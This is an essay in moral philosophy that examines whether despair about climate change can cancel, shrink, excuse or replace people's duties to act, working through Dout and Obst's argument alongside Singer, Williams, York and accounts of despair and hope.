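# Whether despair about a cause reduces the duties of those working on it

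## What it means for a duty to ask too much, and what despair is

"Demandingness from despair" is an argument in moral philosophy about people who care about a problem and believe that nobody will solve it. According to the argument, thinking about the problem hurts them so much that no action requiring such thought can be their duty. Cody Dout and Arthur Obst (2023) named the argument and opposed it in *Individual Responsibility and the Ethics of Hoping for a More Just Climate Future*. After one of them gave a talk on what individuals owe, a listener said that they didn't worry about their own emissions because thinking about them was "just too depressing". The listener did not deny that the emissions might do harm. There are several ways in which pain of this sort might change what a person owes.

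### The demandingness objection

A duty is something it is wrong for a person not to do. Many people feel that there is a limit to how much a duty can burden someone. Philosophers have turned that feeling into an objection: because complying with a supposed duty would burden a person too much, the person does not have that duty, or a moral theory is false because it implies that they do.

Much of the modern debate responds to Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer asked what people in rich countries owed to the people of East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people refugees by November 1971. He started from the principle that anyone who can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. He thought a weaker version was enough for his purposes, in which anyone who can prevent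 something very bad without giving up anything morally significant ought to do so. In his example, a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond plainly ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes is trivial beside the child's death.

Singer then argued that it makes no moral difference that Bengal is far away or that many other people could help. Nobody thinks the passer-by may walk past the pond because others have also seen the child and are doing nothing. He concluded that people who buy new clothes to look well-dressed ought to give the money to famine relief instead.

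Most people would call such a gift generous and would not blame anyone for keeping the money. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning that they are good but not strictly required by duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) dates the modern secular discussion of them to a 1958 article by J. O. Urmson. Singer denied that famine relief is supererogatory, and people who raise a demandingness objection against him usually want to show that it is.

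Singer anticipated this complaint. He accepted that, in the world as it was, his argument implied that people ought to work full time to relieve great suffering, with some allowance for the fact that exhausted people achieve less. He saw no reason to count this against the argument rather than against ordinary standards of behaviour. However, his principle limits the sacrifice it demands, and the weaker version is fairly generous to the despairing because it releases anyone who would have to sacrifice something morally significant. Weeks of real anguish would seem to qualify, though muddy clothes do not. So a person can accept the weaker principle and still take the listener's remark seriously, and the dispute then depends on how much the thinking hurts.

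Philosophers who accept the objection disagree about when a duty becomes too demanding. Some say it does when it pushes a person below a fixed level of well-being, and others when the loss is too big, however much the person has left. Still others compare the loss with the benefit, and ask whether other people gain enough to justify it. If the limit is a fixed level of well-being, even a little pain from despair can release someone who is already close to that level. A person in despair is much less likely to be released if the loss is weighed against the benefit, because their misery is then compared with everything the action might prevent. When a catastrophe is looming, the expected benefit is very large unless the action has almost no chance of working.

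In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) objected to utilitarianism, the theory that people ought to do whatever produces the most happiness overall, for reasons other than the size of the sacrifice it demands. He tested the theory on two cases. In the first case, George, an unemployed chemist with a young family, can have a job in a laboratory that does research for chemical and biological warfare. He opposes such research, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. In the second, Jim, a visitor to a small South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim kills one himself.

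A utilitarian tells George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and according to Williams finds both answers obvious. Williams thought the answer was wrong for George and probably right for Jim, but he objected to how the utilitarian reaches both. People build their lives around certain projects and attitudes, which Williams called commitments. Expecting George to set his aside whenever other people's plans change the utilitarian calculation cuts him off from the convictions his actions come from. Williams called this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

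Dout and Obst cite Williams for the idea that cost limits duty, which they assume rather than defend at length. But his argument is hard to use in their listener's defense. Williams expressly denied that his point was how disagreeable it is to abandon a central project. Once a person regards his moral feelings merely as unpleasant experiences, he argued, they weigh almost nothing in a case like Jim's, where one man's feelings are set against many lives. Such feelings deserve attention because they express a thought about what is right. Someone who says a subject is too depressing to think about is treating the feeling only as a discomfort.

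A composer could appeal to integrity if a duty of daily climate activism pulled her away from music. Someone who has built her life around the climate would find that harder, because the work that hurts her comes from her own convictions.

### Four things despair might do to a duty

Suppose a volunteer has agreed to count the nests in a shrinking seabird colony every week. She now believes the colony will die out, and each visit leaves her miserable for days.

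Her despair might cancel the duty. If it does, she may stay at home and owes no explanation or amends. If she goes anyway, she does something good that duty doesn't require.

It might only shrink the duty. Perhaps no one can now ask her for more than one count a month, but it would still be wrong for her to stop altogether.

It might instead excuse her. An excuse removes or lowers blame for failing in a duty without cancelling the duty. If she misses a count in a week when she can barely get out of bed, she has still failed in her duty and ought to tell the others about the gap in the record, but they have no good reason to be angry with her.

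Finally, despair might replace the duty with another. She need not go to the colony herself, but she must ring the coordinator in time for somebody else to go.

People who say that despair "lets someone off" rarely specify which of these they mean, and the practical differences are large. If the duty is cancelled, the nests go uncounted and nobody is at fault. If it is replaced, the count still takes place and the volunteer only has to make one telephone call. An excuse is of little use to her on Sunday evening, when she is deciding what to do on Monday. It affects how others should judge a failure but doesn't permit her to plan one, so if all she can say is that people would forgive her for not going, she still ought to go.

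Dout and Obst write that the argument from despair might "excuse" all of an individual's climate obligations. But the conclusion they attribute to it, that morality does not require the actions at all, is cancellation, which is stronger than an excuse. They also mention a weaker possibility, that despair is an obstacle to moral motivation. This is a psychological point and does not change the duty, since the volunteer can find it very hard to make herself go and still be obliged to do the count. The listener's remark is compatible with all these readings.

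### Despair, hopelessness and pessimism

People use the word "despair" for both a bleak forecast and a state of mind. Jack Kwong (2024), in *Despair and Hopelessness*, retells an example from the philosopher Ariel Meirav that shows despair is more than a bleak forecast. Meirav brings home a lottery ticket, full of enthusiasm, and his wife despairs. Both want to win, and both believe that winning is possible but very unlikely. So neither their desires nor their beliefs about the odds explain the difference between them.

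Dout and Obst start from a definition on which to despair is to disbelieve in the possibility of something one deeply desires, and to feel pain about it. Meirav's example is a problem for this definition, because the wife despairs of winning without thinking it impossible. Milona and Stockdale (2025), in *Despair*, reject the impossibility requirement for the same reason. A cat lover may know that a cat can live to be twenty, want this badly for her own cat, and still despair of it.

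Milona and Stockdale propose that despair is a form of sadness. Sadness is the experience of a loss, and a despairing person feels that she has lost her reasons to take a desired outcome seriously, for example by working towards it or preparing for it. They add two conditions. First, she must believe or feel that the outcome will not come about. An injured athlete who can no longer help her team to the championship has lost her reasons to train for it, but she does not despair of the championship if she still thinks the team may win. Second, the loss must seem decisive to her, so that she sees no point in going on. Despair is painful because she still desires the outcome.

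Two details of this account bear on duty. Milona and Stockdale hold that nobody can simply choose to stop despairing, so merely telling someone to cheer up is useless. They also observe that despair defeats only the reasons tied to the outcome. A writer who despairs of ever publishing her book may carry on because she promised a dying relative that she would finish it. Her despair still weakens her motivation, but the promise gives her a reason to finish that doesn't depend on publication.

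Kwong instead distinguishes hoping for something from being hopeful about it. On his view, to hope for something is roughly to want it and believe that one can get it, while to be hopeful is to have positive thoughts and feelings about the chances. A person with every symptom of COVID-19 can hope that she does not have it without being at all hopeful. Kwong calls the loss of hope "hopelessness". Despair is the loss of hopefulness, so a person in despair can still hope.

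Milona and Stockdale agree that hope and despair can coexist, but they think Kwong's account of despair is too broad. A worrier may dwell on threats and poor odds all day without feeling that there is no point. The disagreement affects how many people the argument from despair could cover. A great many people despair about the climate if gloomy thoughts about the chances are enough, but the group is smaller and worse off if despair requires a sense of decisive loss.

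Béatrice Han-Pile (2025), in *Guises of Despair*, focuses more on why people despair. Despair can come from desire, when a person cannot stop wanting something of great value but believes it can never come about. Someone who manages to give up the desire is resigned rather than in despair. Despair can also come from loss, when a person believes something of great value has gone and will not return. Han-Pile's example of this kind of despair is Oscar Wilde, who wrote from prison about losing the love of Lord Alfred Douglas and about a year in which he did nothing but "wring my hands in impotent despair".

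Han-Pile's account emphasises paralysis more than the others do. The despairing person cannot act because she is torn between a desire and the belief that nothing will satisfy it. Inability would be a different defence from pain, and complete inability would be a stronger one, since few people think anyone has a duty to do what she cannot do. Wilde's case suggests that the inability is often incomplete. On Han-Pile's reading, Wilde later judged that he had kept just enough agency to be accountable for sinking into listlessness and self-pity, so his despair seems to be only a partial excuse. She also argues that despair always involves handling the evidence poorly, even when the gloomy forecast comes true. That claim is contestable, but anyone who accepts it has a reason to distrust forecasts made in despair.

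These philosophers differ, but they all describe despair as a painful loss of hope for something a person deeply wants, whether that hope is what Kwong calls hoping or what he calls hopefulness. Pessimism is only the belief that the outcome is unlikely, so a person can have either without the other. Suppose two people are campaigning to stop a dam. One is a pessimist who puts the chance of failure at 90%. She wishes it were lower, but she doesn't despair, because she thinks one chance in ten is well worth a year's work, and she sleeps soundly. The other puts the chance of failure at 30%, so he expects to win, yet he despairs. Whenever he opens the file, he feels that the valley is already under water and that there is no point in writing another letter.

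Hope at poor odds and despair at good odds are both plausible. Milona and Stockdale discuss a case from the philosopher Adrienne Martin in which two patients with terminal cancer join an experimental drug trial. Bess knows that she has about a 1% chance of a cure and calls it her lifeline. Alan does not see a cure as a real possibility for him, and takes part to help future patients. Milona and Stockdale's own example of despair at good odds is a medical student at the top of her class, with supportive family and friends. She believes that she will get through medical school, but she slips into despair when she thinks of the years ahead.

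We cannot tell whether a person despairs from how likely she thinks failure is. Suppose a campaigner puts the chance of failure at 90% but feels no anguish about it, so the argument from despair does not apply to her. Only the belief that her next letter would make no difference could excuse her from writing it, and she does not believe that.

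## The argument that despair makes duties too demanding

The argument from despair is about people who do feel anguish. Dout and Obst set it out in three steps:

1. Thinking about climate change is a substantial psychological burden while climate injustice continues and seems inevitable.
2. Taking on this burden is too demanding.
3. So all climate action that involves the burden is too demanding to be a duty.

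They reject the argument because living in despair is normally wrong, so the burden of giving up such a life cannot cancel a duty. They could instead have asked whether thinking about the climate stops people from getting on with their lives, but they did not think their training as philosophers equipped them to settle that. The first two steps therefore still need testing.

For the first step, they cite a survey of climate anxiety among young people by Hickman and colleagues, and a 2017 American Psychological Association report that linked climate change to trauma, depression, and lasting helplessness and fatalism. From these they conclude only that there "may be" substantial burdens, and expect older people to feel much the same. Some of the harms in the report, such as post-traumatic stress, could come from living through a flood rather than from thinking about one.

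For the second step, they rely on what despair is like. A despairing person can hardly think calmly about the thing she despairs of, and the pain may get in the way of her own projects. If she has found some comfort in forgetting, a duty to keep adjusting how she lives takes that comfort away. She also has to think even more about the cause to work out how she can best help.

All this makes it believable that the burden is heavy, but a heavy burden isn't necessarily too heavy. Parents of a newborn lose months of sleep, and few people would say they may stop feeding the baby at night. In making the case for the argument, Dout and Obst move from a "substantial moral demand" to one that is too demanding without saying where the limit lies.

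### Why it reaches recycling and voting

Most philosophers who write about individual climate duties already think there is a limit to how much those duties can demand. Nearly everything people do uses energy, from eating and showering to having children, so a duty to eliminate one's own emissions would take over a person's life. The limit is intuitive but harder to explain. Hickey (2021), in *The Demandingness of Individual Climate Duties*, argues that Augustin Fragnière's distinction between "concentrated" and "spread" harm fails to justify it.

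Wherever the limit comes from, it normally leaves the easy duties in place. A woman may fly across the country to a relative's funeral, but she can't claim that giving up a pointless drive in a car that burns a lot of petrol is too demanding, because she would lose almost nothing. Dout and Obst count recycling, carrying canvas bags, reusing a water bottle and turning off electronics among these easy duties.

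The argument from despair could undermine even duties that take little money or effort, because fulfilling them can still be distressing. Turning off a lamp takes a second, but a man who does it for the sake of the climate may be reminded of everything he is trying to forget and be miserable for the rest of the evening.

Many of the philosophers who doubt that individuals have to cut their own emissions say that people should take collective action instead. The argument applies to collective action too, since people who write letters, protest or organise their neighbours also have to think about the problem, probably more than people who recycle. Dout and Obst consider one possible exception, a duty to vote Green, which might come up only every other year or so. They conclude that it isn't one, because a conscientious voter has to study the candidates' records and plans on the climate.

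### The argument as numbered premises

The three steps depend on some assumptions that Dout and Obst leave in the background. With those added, the argument about a despairing person runs as follows:

1. She suffers when she thinks about climate change.
2. She suffers so much that morality cannot require her to think about it.
3. If morality cannot require her to think about it, morality cannot require any action for which she would have to think about it.
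4. So morality cannot require any climate action for which she would have to think about climate change.
5. Every climate action requires her to think about climate change.
6. So morality cannot require her to take any climate action.

Lines 1 to 4 cover only actions that require painful thought. To reach a conclusion about climate action in general, the argument also needs line 5, the claim that every climate action requires such thought. Dout and Obst come close to asserting this when they write that it is hard to think of a climate action that doesn't involve regularly contemplating climate change.

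As it stands, the claim is false. People usually have to think about a problem to work out what they ought to do about it, but they don't have to think about it again every time they act. Someone who recycles because the council empties the bin on Tuesdays may not think about the climate for months. Someone else can spend one bad afternoon setting up a monthly donation and a timer on the heating, and then leave both alone. Even the voter can ask a friend she trusts which candidate has the best record.

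A defender of the argument could retreat to the claim that every climate action takes at least a little thought about the climate. This is more plausible, but it no longer fits with line 2. Perhaps morality cannot require a despairing person to spend her evenings reading about collapsing ice sheets, but that doesn't show she can't have a duty that takes thirty seconds' thought about a light switch. The argument seems to cover every climate action only because "thinking about climate change" means hours of brooding in one premise and a moment's attention in another. For some people, a moment's attention may reliably set off hours of brooding, but then the argument applies only to them, not to everyone who despairs.

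Line 3, which moves from the thinking to the action, also has a problem. Nobody has a duty to run ten miles for its own sake, but a father may have to run ten miles if his child is badly hurt and there is no other way to get help. Whether a burden is too much to require can depend on its purpose. So line 3 works only if morality can never require the painful thinking, however much good would come of it, and this assumes a fixed limit on the suffering morality can require.

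### Whether any limit stays fixed

York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, argues that an objection to a moral theory cannot rest on such a limit. According to York, people who call a theory too demanding may mean that the sacrifice it requires exceeds a fixed threshold (a cost-based complaint) or that the sacrifice is too great given the reasons for making it (a reasons-based complaint). If a theory implied that a man must die so that everyone in the world could have a free latte, we could make the reasons-based complaint, because the lattes would not be a good enough reason for him to die.

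York's main case against the fixed threshold is a village where people agree to take turns keeping watch at night. A guard who sees attackers must blow a horn, although the noise will draw them to her and may get her killed. Almost everyone would say she has to, because the others depend on her and she slept safely while they kept watch. So ordinary morality sometimes requires people to risk their lives.

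Someone who believes in a fixed threshold can answer that attacks are rare, so the villagers' rule is not very demanding in general, even though it is extremely demanding for this guard. York then imagines that attackers come every few nights. The rule is now very demanding in general, but the guard still has to blow the horn. The defender of the threshold can answer that ordinary morality becomes this demanding only in unusual circumstances, whereas utilitarianism would be this demanding in almost any circumstances. York replies that nobody can survey all the ways the world might have been and count those in which ordinary morality is extremely demanding. Even the duty to look after one's children has been very demanding for people in famines and wars.

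This last reply is the most open to doubt, since we might care only about worlds fairly like our own, and York calls the whole set of arguments "far from conclusive". But the case of the guard alone is a problem for the argument from despair, because if she must risk death, it is hard to believe that nobody ever has to put up with an evening of misery.

A defender might point out that the guard made an agreement and the listener who found emissions too depressing to think about did not. But York has other cases without an agreement. When terrorists attack an airport, a parent has to collect a helpless child before running for the door, even if this puts the parent in greater danger.

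If the limit depends on reasons, people have to make the argument from despair separately for each action. The same miserable evening might not be worth enduring to remember a canvas bag, but well worth enduring to stop a new coal plant. Dout and Obst worry that despair could cancel even the easiest duties. It may indeed cancel those most easily, because using a canvas bag achieves so little, but it is much less likely to cancel a duty to do something effective.

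### Pain compared with money and time

When we weigh the reasons for a duty against the burden of carrying it out, the pain of despair clearly counts for something, but we still have to decide how much. Misery can be as bad as a migraine, and if stuffing envelopes gave a volunteer migraines, we would count them as part of her burden, along with the time she spent.

Some costs might still count more than others. Woollard (2016), in *Dimensions of Demandingness*, responds to philosophers who say that the demandingness objection relies on unjustified distinctions between types of cost. Woollard describes three sets of cases that suggest we do assume such distinctions when we use the objection, and argues that each needs its own explanation.

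Some differences between pain and money support the argument that despair makes duties too demanding. A campaign can refund a volunteer's train fare, but it can't give her back a night's sleep. Other differences weaken the argument. The fare is the same whatever her mood, whereas the pain of a task often depends on how she does it. She can't simply decide to stop despairing, but she may be able to work in the morning rather than at midnight, or ask a colleague to read the worst chapter of the report and tell her what she needs to know. If she could easily avoid most of the pain, only the rest should count against the duty.

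Despair also hurts because the person cares. A man whose oldest friend is dying may find visiting her far more painful than her other friends do, because he loves her more. Few people would conclude that he has less of a duty to visit her than they have. If we treated his pain as an ordinary burden, like a long drive, we would have to say that loving her more reduced his duty to her. People who despair about the climate tend to care about it a great deal, and it would be similarly odd if caring released them from their duties. There are limits, though. If the visits left him unable to look after his own children, we would tell him to phone her instead.

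York makes a related remark about a soldier who keeps the codes for nuclear weapons secret while his captors torture his family in front of him. It would be strange for the soldier to complain afterwards about the harm to himself rather than the harm to his family.

Despair can also make an action hard to do without making it very painful. McElwee (2023), in *Cost and Psychological Difficulty*, argues that philosophers usually measure how demanding a duty is only by the loss of welfare, and that psychological difficulty matters separately. For example, a man who owes his sister an apology may put off calling her for ten years, even though the call would take five minutes and he would probably feel better for it. McElwee uses difficulty to explain why it seems permissible for people to favour themselves over others, their loved ones over strangers, and their own short-term good over their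 long-term good. The rival view is that difficulty makes a duty more demanding only when it leads to further costs.

Suppose a woman can't bring herself to open an email about a petition, although she knows from experience that she feels no worse once she has signed. If only welfare counts, she has almost no objection to signing, but if McElwee is right, she has some objection because signing is hard for her.

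This argument may not be strong. Hartford (2022) observes in *Difficulty & quality of will* that people often treat difficulty as a reason to blame someone less, but that it sometimes seems to have little or no bearing on responsibility. A man who finds it very hard to be polite to waiters is not much less to blame when he insults one. The woman with the email deserves more sympathy, but she could ask a friend to sit beside her while she opens it, and she ought to try that before concluding that she has no duty to sign.

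### The view that morality is simply demanding

Some people deny that any of these burdens limits what we owe. *Morality Is Still Demanding*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, complains that people call good deeds supererogatory merely because it would be inconvenient if they were duties: "The universe made you no promise that morality would not be demanding." Someone who reasons that he should give away his last dollar needs a further argument to justify giving less. By the same standard, a despairing person who concludes that she ought to write a letter isn't excused merely because it would be painful to write.

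Philosophers have defended similar views by questioning the feeling that morality requires too much. Braddock (2013) argues that this feeling is unreliable because its causes are unreliable. Berkey (2016), in *The demandingness of morality*, finds the same weakness in two defences of moderate moral views, and concludes that even moderate principles may require far more of well-off people than their defenders usually accept. The feeling that a duty is too depressing seems especially open to this criticism, since the person who has it is in pain and would get some relief if it were correct.

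York explains that Shelly Kagan and David Sobel have asked why critics complain about the burdens created by what a theory requires but not about those created by what it permits. If despairing people are permitted to do nothing about the climate, the burden falls on people who live where it floods, and they are presumably distressed as well.

One reader of the forum post asked what it could mean to call an act obligatory if nobody does it. They took "obligatory" to mean that we all agree to think badly of anyone who fails to act, and they could not think badly of people who give away half their income. Another reader pointed out that utilitarians such as Singer use "obligatory" for whatever a person has most reason to do, while most people connect it with blame. The post's writer answered that they were discussing the force of moral reasons and took no position on blame.

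People who disagree about despair may be using "duty" in these different ways. If a duty is whatever a person has most reason to do, her misery counts, but it will rarely outweigh a good chance of preventing a disaster. The argument from despair is stronger if a duty is whatever we would blame her for neglecting, because few of us would blame a woman who can't face the news. But anyone who ties duty this closely to blame will find it hard to say that she failed in her duty and had an excuse, which York thinks we need to be able to say.

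In the talk *Demandingness objections in ethics*, McElwee argued that demandingness objections apply mainly to what a theory requires, not to how it ranks actions. So even if a person shows that writing the letter is too demanding to be a duty, it may still be better if she writes it.

### How much distress a task adds

An invented example, with invented figures, shows which part of a person's distress counts. A residents' group in a town that keeps flooding asks two people, Ruth and Daniel, to check a river gauge once a week and report anything unusual. Both despair of saving the town.

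Ruth thinks about the floods every day and is distressed for about five hours a week. Taking on the gauge would add half an hour. Daniel has managed not to think about the floods, and in a normal week they cause him no distress. If he checked the gauge, he would ruminate for three hours afterwards.

Only the added burden of a task counts against it, meaning the distress it causes beyond what the person would suffer without it. If they checked the gauge, Ruth would be distressed for five and a half hours a week and Daniel for three. Ruth would be distressed for five of those hours anyway, and Daniel for none, so the added burden is half an hour for her and three hours for him, or six times as much. Her higher total therefore doesn't give her the better case for refusing.

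The argument from despair is therefore strongest for someone who avoids the subject and weaker for someone who faces it every day. This may surprise people who think constant suffering over a problem gives them the best claim to be excused from duties. Dout and Obst's listener seems much more like Daniel than Ruth.

Hours are a crude measure of burden, however. Ruth's extra half-hour might be what keeps her awake at night or, if duty stops at a fixed level of well-being, what takes her below that level. But checking the gauge might instead calm her. It would then reduce her burden, and the argument would not apply to her.

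Daniel's three hours of rumination a week might not last either. If the time halved each week, it would total less than six hours however long he carried on. Ruth's half-hour a week adds up to 26 hours in a year, so she would have more to complain about than he would. But if his distress never faded, it would take up 156 hours in a year. He can't tell from one bad evening which to expect, so it seems fair to ask him to try the gauge for a month before he gives it up.

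Another reason to be wary of Daniel's claim is that the task hurts him so much partly because he has avoided the subject for so long. Someone who hasn't opened his post for a year will probably find the first envelope terrifying, and we can sympathise with him without thinking he owes his creditors any less.

### When the whole job is too much

Ruth can reply that her tasks may together demand too much of her even if no single task does. Suppose she works in the town's flood office and all five hours of her weekly distress come from the job, which consists of ten tasks that each add half an hour. If we assume she will do the other nine, any one task adds too little distress for her to object to it. But the ten together add five hours, which may be too much, and she would be free of all of it if she resigned.

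This is a good reply, and it applies to more than jobs. A single donation of ten pounds is trivial for most people, but enough of them would ruin anyone. Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, notes that theories such as utilitarianism seem demanding in more than one dimension, one of which he calls breadth. A painful subject that fills every working day is a broad demand in the ordinary sense of the word, even if each task is light. The same could be true of a life full of petitions, meetings and careful shopping. A despairing person might then be free to do only a few of these things, so her duty would shrink but not disappear.

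Ruth's reply gives her a reason to leave the job or do less of it. It does not allow her to keep the job and skip whichever task she faces this morning, because that task still adds only half an hour. In the version of York's village with frequent attacks, people who don't want to take part in the watch can live in a nearby village that is less safe. A villager might reasonably decide that a lifetime of watches is too much for her, and move. But if she is on watch tonight and sees attackers coming, she has to blow the horn, even if she has already decided to move.

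If Ruth can't afford to resign, she can ask her manager to take away some of the ten tasks. She should start with the one that hurts her most relative to the good it does, which might be reading the angry comments on the office's website. The last task she gives up should be warning people to leave their homes when the river is rising.

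## Replies that accept the pain but keep the duty

Someone can accept that despair hurts and that there are limits to what morality may ask, yet still think the despairing person has to act. Dout and Obst see two ways to defend this view. The first is to show that she can do her duty and still achieve what she wants in life. A violinist who fears that visiting her sick father will ruin her career may find that he lives ten minutes from the concert hall. The second is to show that the life she wants to protect is wrong, so morality need not leave room for it. A man who runs a dog-fighting ring would lose his friends and income if he gave it up, but these losses don't justify carrying on.

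Dout and Obst treat a life of climate despair as more like the dog-fighting ring than the violinist's career, so they have to show that such a life is wrong, at least in normal circumstances.

### What citizens owe when institutions fail

Their case starts from the idea that citizens delegate problems such as climate change to their governments. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that when this arrangement fails, the responsibility falls back on the citizens. Parents who have hired a babysitter can go out for the evening, but if the babysitter doesn't turn up, they are still responsible for the child. In the same way, citizens whose institutions fail have to solve the problem themselves or build institutions that will. Dout and Obst know of no philosopher in the debate who thinks individuals have no responsibility to seek climate justice.

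On this view, the worse the institutions are, the more each citizen has to do. People are also most likely to despair when institutions fail badly, so citizens find their duty hardest to face when they have the most to do.

Dout and Obst then draw on Darrel Moellendorf's work on hope as a political virtue to argue that despair makes people less able to fight for just institutions and stops them from demanding such institutions. Someone who despairs because millions of people will starve next year won't think to demand that anyone feed them. If most citizens live like this, injustice is almost certain to continue. Dout and Obst conclude that it is wrong to live in despair, by which they mean never fighting for justice or thinking to demand it. The comfort of such a life therefore can't limit a person's duties.

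### Acting in hope without feeling it

They conclude that the duty is to act in hope, which doesn't require anyone to feel hopeful. Acting in hope means acting as one ought to if the hoped-for outcome were possible, even while doubting that it will come. They explain this through Philip Pettit's theory of hope, which they find helpful but do not fully endorse. Suppose Maggie wants a more just climate future and believes it is possible, but does nothing to bring it about. She hopes for that future on a simple account of hope, but on Pettit's account she seems to despair, because she doesn't act as she ought to if she believed that the future was possible and that her efforts could matter.

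However, Maggie may feel no pain, so she may not be in despair in the sense that the listener at the talk was. Dout and Obst use "despair" for a painful state when they set out the argument from despair, and for a way of behaving when they explain what is wrong with it. On their account only the behaviour is wrong, so a woman who is miserable about the climate but still goes to the planning meeting has done what they ask.

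Dout and Obst require people to act in hope rather than to feel it, partly because it is unclear how far people can control their hopes. A bank can tell a clerk to be polite to a customer he dislikes, but it can't tell him to like the customer. Dout and Obst do suspect that people have some control over hope, and quote the writer Rebecca Solnit, who thinks despair is often "a bad habit and a reflex". They tentatively call hope a virtue because feeling it makes it easier to act in hope.

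Moellendorf thinks hope itself is morally required, according to *Climate Hope*, La Vie des idées' review of his book on the subject. He bases this on the precautionary principle that people must take the necessary steps to avoid a catastrophe if they can observe or infer some of its possible causes and prevention would not cost more than the catastrophe. But a person could take all of those steps without feeling hopeful, so the principle seems to support a duty to act in hope better than a duty to hope.

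It also matters what people are supposed to hope for. Dout and Obst accept that ideal climate justice is now impossible. They cite United Nations figures showing that climate emergencies since 2000 have killed 1.23 million people and affected about 4 billion, with death rates in poorer nations more than four times those in richer ones. Nobody can fully repair that harm, but the future can still be less hot than it would otherwise have been, and vulnerable communities can still gain the power to decide how they adapt. Things can always get worse, so there is always some harm left to prevent.

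In *Doing Our Best*, Tremblay D'Ettorre draws on the philosopher Kathryn Norlock to argue that people who keep replacing a large hope with smaller, more feasible goals may end up despairing and burning out. A campaigner who gives up on limiting warming to 1.5°C and settles for 1.7°C, then for 2°C, has to accept defeat several times. Tremblay D'Ettorre thinks people can instead have a duty to work towards an infeasible goal, by which she means one that is very unlikely to be achieved rather than strictly impossible. They can admit that the situation is hopeless, do their best anyway, and return to the same task the next day.

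The philosopher Mara van der Lugt similarly holds that people will still have a duty to prevent what suffering they can after the climate has passed points of no return, according to New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness*. Some despairing people may find this duty easier to accept than acting in hope, because they don't have to imagine success. A hospice nurse, for example, can look after a dying man well without behaving as if he might recover.

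None of this makes the work less painful. The woman at the planning meeting still has to read about the floods. Dout and Obst suggest that acting in hope might ease her grief, because she would be thinking about what is still possible, but that is the kind of psychological claim they meant to avoid.

### Why the duty differs between people

If citizens have this duty because unjust institutions depend on their passivity, people on whom the institutions depend less may have less of a duty. Stockdale (2019), in *Social and Political Dimensions of Hope*, looked at hope from the standpoint of people in different social positions. On Dout and Obst's reading, she doubts that hope is practically rational for oppressed people resisting their own oppression, because they often depend on privileged people to realise their hopes, and because hope can keep them comfortable inside a system that is failing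 them.

Stockdale developed the idea in a later book, *Hope Under Oppression*. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she argues that hope is especially risky for oppressed people because the world so often disappoints them, and disappointment can turn into bitterness. But she also thinks bitterness can be appropriate, since it directs attention to the people and institutions that the oppressed have good reason to have lost hope in.

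Stockdale's doubt about hope draws on Derrick Bell, an American legal scholar who argued that racism in the United States is permanent. He thought that faith in equality laws had kept Black Americans hopeful but had come to do them more harm than good. Dout and Obst agree with Stockdale that it is often wishful to hope that courts and legislators will put things right. But they think she is wrong that Bell rejected hope more generally, since he also believed that continued struggle could bring unexpected gains.

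Bell liked to tell the story of Biona MacDonald, who was helping organise school desegregation in a small Mississippi community in 1964. Her son had lost his job, the bank was trying to foreclose on her home, and someone had fired shots through her living-room window. When Bell asked where she found the courage to continue, she told him she was an old woman and lived "to harass white folks". Bell emphasised that she had not said she expected to win.

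In *A Critique of Professor Derrick A. Bell's Thesis*, Clark disputes Bell's view that racism will never decline. But if Clark is right, MacDonald had even more reason to act, so Dout and Obst can use cases like hers without settling that dispute.

Whether MacDonald acted in hope is less clear. Stockdale thinks people can resist injustice out of bitterness, or out of faith, described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews as a deep belief in the intrinsic value of what one is doing. Dout and Obst worry that people who act from such motives won't respond properly to evidence about what works. That is a fair worry about which actions they will choose, but it gives us no reason to say that MacDonald failed in her duty, because on Dout and Obst's definition she could act in hope while doubting that she would win.

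Dout and Obst recommend that people with little influence over governments take what they call extra-political action, meaning action outside elections, lawsuits and approved forms of protest. Their main example is the free breakfast programme that the Black Panther Party started in 1969. They say the programme fed thousands of schoolchildren a day at its peak and alarmed the head of the FBI, and that the federal government eventually helped to break it up. They think the programme's visibility put pressure on politicians, who permanently authorised a national school breakfast programme in 1975.

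The order of events doesn't prove that the Panthers brought about the national programme, but the children who came in 1969 got breakfast whatever Congress did later. This is an advantage for someone in despair, because the person cooking can see the result the same morning without having to think about the whole history of American racism.

Dout and Obst ask more of privileged people because they have more time, money and power over laws and institutions, and lose less if they fail. For example, a cleaner could lose her job for spending an afternoon protesting, while a tenured professor would lose only the time. They conclude that privileged citizens of rich countries have to press their governments for specific laws to move away from fossil fuels. They also tentatively suggest that oppressed people who act in despair are less to blame.

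They are harsher about despair among the privileged, which they think is often a form of moral corruption. They take this term from Gardiner and use it for a tendency to obscure the morally important features of one's situation to avoid or play down one's duties. People who benefit from an unjust arrangement have a motive to believe that nobody can change it, because then they can keep what they have.

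That is a good reason for suspicion, but not proof. Altehenger observes that despair seems a natural reaction to climate change, the suffering that comes with it and the lack of political action, and rich people can have that reaction too. Selective despair would be stronger evidence of self-deception. Suppose a man finds emissions too depressing to think about, yet checks the price of his oil shares every morning and can explain in detail why a carbon tax would be bad for them. He can evidently think about the subject when he has something to gain. A woman who finds emissions just as depressing, and has sold her oil shares because she can't bear to look at them, is probably not fooling herself in this way.

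### Whether the reply assumes what it has to prove

The listener could object that Dout and Obst have assumed the duty in dispute. Dog-fighting is cruel whether or not the man has a duty to give it up, but a life of despair is supposed to be wrong because the despairing person neglects her duty to pursue justice, and she denies having that duty. Dout and Obst accept that burdens can limit duties, so she can reasonably ask why her burden doesn't limit this one.

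These replies base the citizen's duty on the failure of institutions, and despair plays no part in that argument. The despairing person probably accepts the argument when it applies to other people, since she badly wants somebody to do something. So she has a duty too, unless her pain is bad enough to release her, and she has to show that it is.

Parents, however, are wholly responsible for their child before they hire a babysitter, whereas a citizen shares responsibility for the climate with millions of others. If most of them do nothing, her fair share won't solve the problem, but a duty to do everyone else's share as well would soon demand too much of her. Dout and Obst say that a duty to act on every injustice would almost surely be overdemanding. So the citizen's duty has a limit, and her pain presumably counts towards it. She may then have to do less than a cheerful citizen, but she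 would still have to do something.

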